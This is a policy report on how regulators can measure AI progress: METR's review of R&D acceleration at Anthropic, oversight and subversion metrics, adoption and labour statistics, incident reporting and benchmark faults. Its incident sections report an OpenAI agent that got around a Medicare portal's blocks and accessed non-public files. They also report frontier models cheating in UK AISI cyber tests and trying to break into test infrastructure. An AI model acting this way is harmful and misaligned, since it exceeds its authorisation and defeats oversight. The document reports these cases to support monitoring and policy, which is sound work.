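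In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji votes to estimate how productive the company's most capable internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. On the assumptions in the table above, a true twelvefold gain would make overall progress about 2.7 times as fast, and a sixfold gain would make it twice as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate but add little support, because staff may be wrong about how much more productive they are.

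A better survey would say exactly what "productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a demanding definition, under which a fourfold gain means the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time. Asking the question this way would make it harder for people to report their speed on one task as though it applied to the whole job.

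### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's investigation was the first detailed outside attempt to measure how far AI speeds up development overall at a leading company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

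Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, a history of its training efficiency improvements, internal surveys, and its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to supply information. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it worked entirely from records and conversations. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR. Their expertise helped, but METR depended on the company it was assessing to find the right evidence.

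The main result that outsiders can examine uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how benchmark tasks vary in difficulty, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

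Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by different reasoning. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. After a single jump, new models start from a higher level but improve at the old rate, whereas after a lasting change they keep pulling further ahead of the old trend. Three unreleased Anthropic models, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, help distinguish the two cases. They finished training between July and October. According to Brinsa, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. However, a few months is a short period for judging a trend.

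METR also based its final judgement on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a tester can grade the result clearly, and open-ended work may have sped up less. The index could also miss real progress. Rodriguez notes METR's point that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

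### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, because it had seen the figures. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez finds the timing persuasive, since the acceleration seems to begin around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence. The case for AI as the main cause depends more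 on why the faster pace lasted, and much of the relevant evidence is redacted.

People still directed the research. METR found that AI mostly assisted them and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This is consistent with Epoch AI's test, in which models fell far short of a human invention. However, researchers described early signs of more independent work. METR found no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months, although it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

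Some specialists had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 and changed his view after reading the assessment. If specialists with good public information can be that far off, a regulator shouldn't base review periods on public forecasts alone.

### The public risk report and the private one

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. When it reaches that point, the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa).

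METR also read the private version of that risk report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

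The August statement was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but readers could not tell whether it was 1.97 or 1.2. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also much smaller than METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Regulators can avoid this problem by requiring companies to report the estimate, its range and the method, not just whether they think they are above or below the threshold. Otherwise, the company alone decides how to treat a result that is too close to the threshold to be certain.

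Rodriguez reports that Anthropic, in its latest filing for a stock market listing, says it has now crossed the line, based on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications. Its public answer had changed from "not yet" to "crossed" in a few months, and most of what outsiders learned in between came from an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen to invite.

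### Models that outsiders can't see

A single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the pace of progress, could still explain the results from Anthropic's released models alone. According to Zvi, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of about 1.7 times in its Haiku documentation, and newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

Release dates are also misleading because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it. METR therefore used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Regulators could require companies to report that date for every frontier model, including those they never release. The date is easy to report, reveals little about how the model works, and puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. The gap between internal use and release would also be worth tracking. If it stays at six months while the pace of progress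 doubles, public models will trail internal ones by what used to be a year's progress.

### What companies allow evaluators to publish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state that the redactions affected important evidence, but not what that evidence contained. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion.

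Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much weaker one against letting officials read the full report in confidence. Zvi suggests that Congress should ask to see the report.

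Terms of access vary between reviews, even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of misalignment risks published on 20 October, drew only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing. Under newer, more generous terms, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

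These arrangements still depend on the company's consent. Midway through the eleven weeks, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. In September the company had published its own figures, which put safety work at about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July, but nobody outside the company has verified them. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not depend on being invited back, but it would still need rules on job offers.

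### Figures a government could require

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D, its effect on AI progress, and whether people can still supervise the work. It recommends using several together, because each has faults that others can reveal. The table covers most of the metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it |
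|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI R&D ability | Whether AI could do the work | Companies |
| Controlled trials comparing people and AI | Differences in performance on real research | Companies, with much more effort |
| Staff surveys | Productivity gains as staff see them | Companies; outside groups could design them |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on AI where errors are costly | Companies; governments in confidence |
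| Researchers' time | What people do as AI takes over tasks | Companies, with outside tracking software |
| Reviews of past oversight | Errors that human checks missed | Companies, with the most effort |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI undermines human control | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Number of researchers | Human labour in AI R&D | Companies; outsiders can estimate it |
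| Distribution of compute | Which work gets the chips | Companies; governments in confidence; outsiders can estimate it |
| Capital share | The part of AI R&D spending that doesn't go on people | Companies; governments in confidence |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do | Companies |

Chan and colleagues single out four indicators for governments: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the capital share. They suggest confidential reporting systems, possibly with published industry-wide totals.

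The capital share would be the easiest to audit, because companies already keep accounts. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute for research, the capital share of its research spending is 75%. This share should rise as AI replaces human labour, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips for larger experiments. If competition for staff doubled everyone's pay, the share would fall to 60% even though nobody had changed how they worked. Officials should therefore also collect the number of researchers.

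Figures on compute need to come from continuous records, because a single week may be unusual, and a company that chose the week could choose a flattering one. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so a 6% share of compute doesn't mean safety gets 6% of the effort. A change in that share over time, measured the same way, would be more informative.

Reports on high-stakes decisions would need an agreed list of which decisions count, such as starting a large training run or changing how a company monitors its agents. Subversion incidents also need an agreed definition, which should include attempts that the company stopped. Otherwise a company that detects and stops attempts could report as few incidents as one that never looks for them.

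Chan and colleagues want these metrics to reveal the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. According to Anthropic's September figures, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious. If the number of agents doubles and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the share of the work that people review halves. The rate of blocked decisions doesn't measure that share, and a low rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

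Industry-wide averages would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide the most important development, a sharp acceleration at one company. If five companies start at the same pace and one triples its pace while the others stay the same, the average rises only 40%. Regulators need each company's figures, even if they publish only the average.

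## Tracking deployment, economic effects and incidents

Most AI rules concern systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants, a chatbot that a teenager talks to, or an agent with access to a company's files. To judge whether such a rule still fits, a regulator needs to know how many people use AI and for what, how it affects them, and how often it goes wrong. By late 2026, official surveys gave a fairly steady picture of how many businesses used AI, but studies of its effect on young workers had conflicting results. Nobody could say whether AI was causing more incidents per use, because the people who counted incidents lacked figures on use.

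### A change of wording in the US business survey

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks and received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover use "in any of its business functions", which adds marketing, accounting and drafting emails.

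The think tank EIG gives an AI adoption rate of 10% in September 2025, under the old question wording, and 17.3% in November, under the new one. An official who compared the two figures without reading the questions would conclude that AI use had risen by 73% in two months. The old series had been growing by 3.9 percentage points a year, or about 0.7 points in two months, so the new wording probably accounts for about 90% of the rise.

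No single correction factor can join the two series. Allen reports jumps that imply a rise from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Multiplying the old figures by 1.73 would give 8% for manufacturing, which is too low, and 39% for professional services, which is too high. A statistics office can avoid this problem by asking half of its sample the old question and half the new one in one round. If each question got 10,000 answers and the sample were treated as a simple random one, the office could estimate the effect of the wording to within about one percentage point.

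AI adoption has grown slowly under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports adoption of between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

### Estimates from 18% to 78%

Other US surveys from about the same time give very different figures. Allen compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms use AI with a survey of individuals, in which 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and a survey of senior executives, which implies that 78% of the workforce works at firms that use AI.

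Part of the difference comes from weighting. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth firm has 210, and only that firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 70% of employees work at a firm that does. Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis probably matter most. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting the bureau's own answers by employment raises the rate only from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives', so most of the gap must have other causes. Allen suggests that small businesses may say yes only if they use AI heavily, that executives may feel pressure to report that they use it, and that some respondents don't know what their colleagues do.

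Employees also use AI without telling their employers. Western Standard's *AI now used by more than one-third of Canadian workers* reports that 35.9% of workers in Canada said they had used generative AI in the previous year, while 19.2% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services. Hidden use may explain some of that gap, but so may the narrower question businesses were asked, which resembles the one the US dropped. To measure hidden use properly, a statistics office would have to survey managers and employees at the same firms.

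Comparisons between countries are even harder. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. In the US survey, the share was only 37% even among firms with at least 250 employees. French firms may be ahead, but the two surveys asked different questions, and the Banque de France questioned firms that already take part in its monthly business survey.

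A yes-or-no question also can't measure how much people use AI. Of the 41% of American workers who used generative AI at work, fewer than a third used it daily. A firm counts as one adopter whether it has one employee using a chatbot or a thousand agents with access to its accounts, although a regulator would care a great deal about the difference.

### Usage records and registered users

AI companies can measure use that employers don't know about, because their computers handle every request. Some publish summaries, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. Company records are more detailed than surveys and available much sooner.

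Anthropic's figures cover only its own customers. If programmers move from Claude to a competitor, coding will shrink in those figures even if programmers everywhere are using more AI. The company also chooses the categories and decides when to publish. Regulators can rarely tell from a conversation what happened next. A request to rank ten job applicants looks the same whether the manager ignored the ranking or rejected five people because of it.

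Registered user counts are simpler, and the EU already uses them when deciding whether to designate a model. They give a rough idea of how many people a fault could affect, but some people open several accounts or stop using the ones they have. A business that builds a model into an app with a million customers may count as a single registered user. Regulators would do better to ask for monthly active users, including people who use the model through another company's product.

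Open-weight models are the biggest gap in both kinds of data. Anyone who downloads one can run it on private hardware, and its developer has no record of what it does there. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve a whole company and an automated system may download the same model a hundred times. Surveys can reach legitimate users of these models, but not people who use them for fraud.

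### Young workers in three countries

In 2026, economists in the US, France and Canada studied whether young people were finding less work in jobs that AI could do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. The Banque de France and the business school HEC studied hiring in more than 1,500 occupations, and Journal du Net describes their study in *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Statistics Canada used its labour force survey, and HeadTopics reports the results in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

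The last row of the table shows the same calculation for each country: the change in the more exposed jobs divided by the change in the less exposed ones.

| | US | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | People employed | New permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Change since late 2022, more exposed jobs | −11% | −28.3% | −6% (from 3.2% to 3.0%) |
| Change since late 2022, less exposed jobs | +10% | −7.5% | −18% (from 4.0% to 3.3%) |
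| More exposed relative to less exposed | 19% lower | 22% lower | 14% higher |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Hiring can fall a long way without much effect on the number of people employed if departures fall too. In France, young people's departures from permanent jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by 23%, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. At the French rates, a company with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 and lose 20 a year would now hire about 14 and lose about 15. It would shrink by only one person a year, but a graduate looking for work would find more than a quarter fewer openings. This fits the French study's finding that firms using AI intensively had hired fewer young people but showed no significant fall in total employment.

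Canada's age group includes 15-year-olds with weekend jobs, which may hide a problem among recent graduates. Each team also defined exposed jobs differently. Exposure usually means that AI could do or help with the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them, although the French researchers found that their scores correlated strongly with usage data Google published in April.

None of the studies proves that AI caused the changes. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the American gap has widened from 15% a year earlier and persists when they exclude technology firms or control for rising interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates widespread use of generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national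 surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already argued, in response to the 2025 version, that attributing the gap to AI was flawed.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied unemployment among Americans aged 18 to 24 between April 2023 and late 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*, the bank attributed a rise of 2.9 percentage points to a shortage of job openings and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills.

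### Why a labour indicator needs a comparison group

Canada's figures are the clearest argument for a comparison group. Youth hiring fell in the jobs most vulnerable to AI, but it fell much more in the jobs AI affects least, so something else was probably depressing the whole market. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, mentions US tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth. An official who looked only at the most vulnerable jobs might well have blamed AI.

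Regulators also need to choose a trend's starting date carefully. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs in Canada fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then corrected.

A comparison group can also mislead. Employment grew in the less exposed American jobs, and if it had stayed flat, the gap would have been 11% instead of 19%. A hiring boom at hospitals could therefore widen the gap even if AI eliminated no jobs.

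Before basing a rule on such a gap, a regulator should compare workers with similar education, check that the two groups followed similar trends before late 2022, and look for the same pattern in a second source of data. It should also choose the age group, baseline and comparison before seeing the next results, because an analyst who chooses them afterwards can find nearly any answer. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab plans to update the American results every month, which would give officials a series to check this way. The evidence available in late 2026 could justify closer monitoring or help for young job seekers in the US and France, but not restrictions on AI based on the claim that it had caused the losses.

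### Press databases and mandatory reports

Incident records track harm more directly than adoption or employment figures do. The two best-known public collections rely on news reports. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database and editors review them, while the OECD uses software to find and group news articles about AI incidents around the world. Both collections are searchable and cover small developers and older kinds of algorithms as well as frontier models, but they over-represent spectacular failures because the press does.

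Mandatory reports can include events that never reached the press. EU and Californian law both require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but many events fall outside the definitions. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or very large damage, while the EU's also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The reports are confidential, although California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. Both systems rely on the company to notice an incident and decide whether it meets the definition.

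Adding the two kinds of record together would count some incidents twice, and a change in either can have several causes. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

The table uses invented figures for AI agents. In each row after the first, the number of reports doubles.

| What changed | Agent tasks | Incidents per million tasks | Share reported | Reports | Reports per million tasks |
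|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 2 | 25% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Use doubled | 200 million | 2 | 25% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Reporting doubled | 100 million | 2 | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| Agents became twice as dangerous | 100 million | 4 | 25% | 100 | 1 |
| Use quadrupled and agents became twice as safe | 400 million | 1 | 25% | 100 | 0.25 |

A regulator can divide the number of reports by the number of tasks to see whether reports are rising because use is growing. In the last row, the rate falls by half even though the number of incidents doubles. Total harm still matters, since 400 incidents hurt more people than 200, but growth in use may call for a different remedy. The denominator also has to match the type of incident. If a regulator divided agent incidents by the number of firms that use AI, the rate would rise whenever existing customers ran more agents.

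Even with the right denominator, a rise in reported incidents could come from better reporting or more dangerous agents. Officials can separate the two if they have two independent lists of the same kind of incident. Suppose the press list has 60 incidents, the mandatory list has 50, and 20 are on both. The press found 20 of the 50 mandatory reports, or 40%. If it found 40% of all incidents, there were 60 / 0.4 = 150. Suppose both lists double the next year. If the overlap rises to 40, the estimated total is 300, so incidents have doubled. If the overlap rises to 80, the estimate is still 150, and only the reporting has improved. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is too low when the most noticeable incidents tend to be on both lists, as they probably would be here, but it is still better than comparing raw counts.

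### The Medicare portal and 98 days of delay

A breach in Australia shows how late information about incidents can arrive. In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. A statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurer, blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent got around the blocks. It accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records.

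| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber agency | 89 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |

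Australian officials were angry that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell them about the breach. OpenAI had known about it for the last 30 of those days, which it said it had spent "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. California's 15-day deadline, if it had applied, would have halved the wait after discovery. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, and it could even give a company a reason not to look for breaches. Regulators should therefore record the time from event to discovery separately from the time from discovery to notification.

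Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's own systems also missed the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why. Emails and texts from Canberra, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show further delays after officials received the notice.

The usual deployment indicators would have missed this incident. The agent was working for OpenAI rather than a customer, so business surveys and counts of registered users did not include it. Press databases could include it only after the government announced it, more than three months late. A monitoring system needs to cover tests in which a model interacts with people or systems outside the company, whether or not the model is on sale.

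### OpenAI's published cases

The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI was searching its records for misbehaviour by its models. The company had disclosed six other cases the week before the government's announcement. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

These cases peak in the autumn when plotted by publication date, but when plotted by the date of the event they peak in late spring and then decline. The decline might mean that OpenAI had fixed the problem, or only that it had not yet finished searching its records for later months. Insurers have the same difficulty with accidents that customers have not yet claimed for, and they adjust recent figures upwards using past delays. A regulator with a series like OpenAI's should do the same, or at least mark the last three months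 as provisional, because news of the Medicare breach took 84 days to reach the victim.

The series is also a poor basis for comparing companies. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed external systems, but each company decides how thoroughly to search and what to publish. The company that discloses the most incidents may have searched most thoroughly. A fair comparison would require them all to search the same share of their records for the same kinds of behaviour and publish how many agent tasks they had searched.

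### Linking reports to records of use

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments link these separate sources of information about AI in use, so that officials can assess risks more accurately, and then link the results to particular remedies. It argues that governments should lead because civil society groups, which do most of this monitoring, have little capacity, and AI companies have little reason to share what they know.

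Medicines regulators already work roughly this way. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects. These reports alert the regulator to a possible problem but can't establish how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The US Food and Drug Administration can then use its Sentinel system to query insurance claims and health records held by other organisations. Those records show how many people took the drug and how many of them fell ill, so officials can compare the rate of illness with the rate among similar people who didn't take it. If the risk is real, they can change the label, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

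Aviation also has a system for reporting near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, controllers and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. NASA runs the system because pilots would be less candid with the agency that can suspend their licences. AI has no equivalent on that scale. A developer whose agent gets past a website's access controls without hurting anyone has little to gain from telling a regulator, so regulators have good reason to offer similar protection for prompt reports.

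In the Medicare case, a linked system would start with one report of an agent getting round a refusal. Officials would ask every large developer how many of its agents an outside website had refused that month, how many had tried to get round the refusal, and how many had succeeded. They would also ask public bodies to check their server logs for the same pattern, which would reveal incidents the developers had missed. If one model caused most of the cases, its developer could restrict that model's internet access. If all models behaved similarly, securing the websites might help more.

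A developer can update a model weekly, whereas a drug stays the same after approval, so the records need to identify the exact version of the model. Server logs and conversations contain private information, so Sentinel's partners keep their records and return mainly summary results. Developers have no logs for open-weight models that people run privately, so officials would depend on reports from victims and website owners.

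A government could start much smaller by requiring any company that files an incident report to state the date of the event, the date of discovery, the model version, and how many similar tasks its systems carried out that month. The company already has most of this information. No public incident database has the task count, which regulators need to calculate an incident rate.

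## Checking that an indicator still measures what it should

An indicator can keep producing numbers long after it has stopped measuring what officials chose it to measure, because test questions leak, testers get better tools, and companies start to optimize for the score. Regulators therefore need to check their indicators on a schedule.

| Fault | Usual effect on the reading | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
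| Saturation | Progress looks slower than it is | Compare the gaps between the best models with the margin of error |
| Contamination | Models look more able | Compare scores on old and newly written questions |
| Bad scoring | Either direction | Have experts review tasks the best models fail, and some they pass |
| Weak construct validity | The score moves and the ability doesn't, or the reverse | Compare scores with results in real use |
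| Selective reporting | Models look more able | Ask for every run, including unpublished ones |
| Changed elicitation | A jump with no change in the model | Retest an old model with the new tools |
| Evaluation awareness | Models look safer, or less able | Compare runs in which the model did and didn't suspect a test |
| Goodhart's law | Whichever direction helps the company | Look for models bunched beside a threshold |

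### Saturation and the real ceiling

MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was useful for about five years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so, as Lee explains, a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%.

Faulty questions distort measured progress well before scores reach the ceiling. GPT-4.1 removed 28% of GPT-4's remaining errors if the highest achievable score is 100%, but 54% if faulty questions lower that ceiling to 93.5%. An official who didn't know about the faulty questions would have underestimated the progress by about half.

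The usual sign of saturation is that the best models' scores bunch together and their order changes from one run to the next. For METR's time horizon, the sign is a widening margin of error. A score well above the ceiling suggests a different fault. The model has probably seen the answer key, because its answers match the key even where the key is wrong.

To find the highest possible score on a test, experts have to check the questions that the best models get wrong, even when scores look low. Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some of the tasks have no solution. If, for example, only 400 can be solved, the model has already solved 85% of them.

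### Contamination and bad scoring in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination means a model saw the test questions or answers during training. Bad scoring means the grading program rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had both problems. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects, and a program checks whether the model's change fixes the bug.

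OpenAI created the SWE-bench Verified task set in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate task. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its staff had audited 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the marking program required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In other cases, it tested for features missing from the task description.

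About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. Even if all the other tasks are sound, a model that can't guess the hidden requirements will score no more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the apparent slowdown may have been caused by flaws in the test rather than slower progress in AI.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. One of them required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details for some tasks, and Google's model did so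 when given only a task's identification number.

The audit doesn't show how much of each model's score came from memorization, and it covered only the tasks that were difficult for o3. But Epoch AI, like OpenAI, has criticized the benchmark, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

Developers can reduce contamination by filtering out of their training data any document that contains a canary string, a unique piece of text that test authors insert for this purpose. This only works if everyone who copies the test keeps the string. Privately written questions are safer but cost more. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

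A model can also find the answers during the test. In cyber tests by the UK's AISI, each of the five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace monitoring.

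One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a setup error, and the model working on it tried to break into AISI's test infrastructure. Testers could set impossible tasks on purpose, provided that they cut off internet access first. If a model is marked as having solved one, either the model cheated or the marking program is broken.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A "reasoning" test might mostly measure memory or reading speed, in which case a model could score higher without reasoning any better.

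*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. About half aimed to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them. About a quarter used whatever tasks were convenient, such as questions from existing exams. The review illustrates the problem with convenient tasks using a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The numbers in its questions are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

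Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, readers can easily mistake luck for progress. If one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 75, the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 12 points either way. The review covered published academic benchmarks, so its percentages may not hold for private tests run by companies and governments, although those tests can have the same faults.

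One warning sign is a score that changes when testers alter something irrelevant, such as the order of the answer options. A more serious one is a score that doesn't predict results in real use. Beginners with AI did far better than beginners without it on biology questions at a computer, but the laboratory trial found no significant difference between its groups. A regulator should write down what a test is supposed to predict before adopting it, then check that prediction on a sample of real cases every year or so.

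### Selective reporting

Developers can mislead regulators with accurate scores if they choose which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, but they openly allowed companies to test several versions privately.

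If all 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by about 10 points in either direction, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submits only one version gets no such advantage, so the leaderboard partly measures how many versions a company tests.

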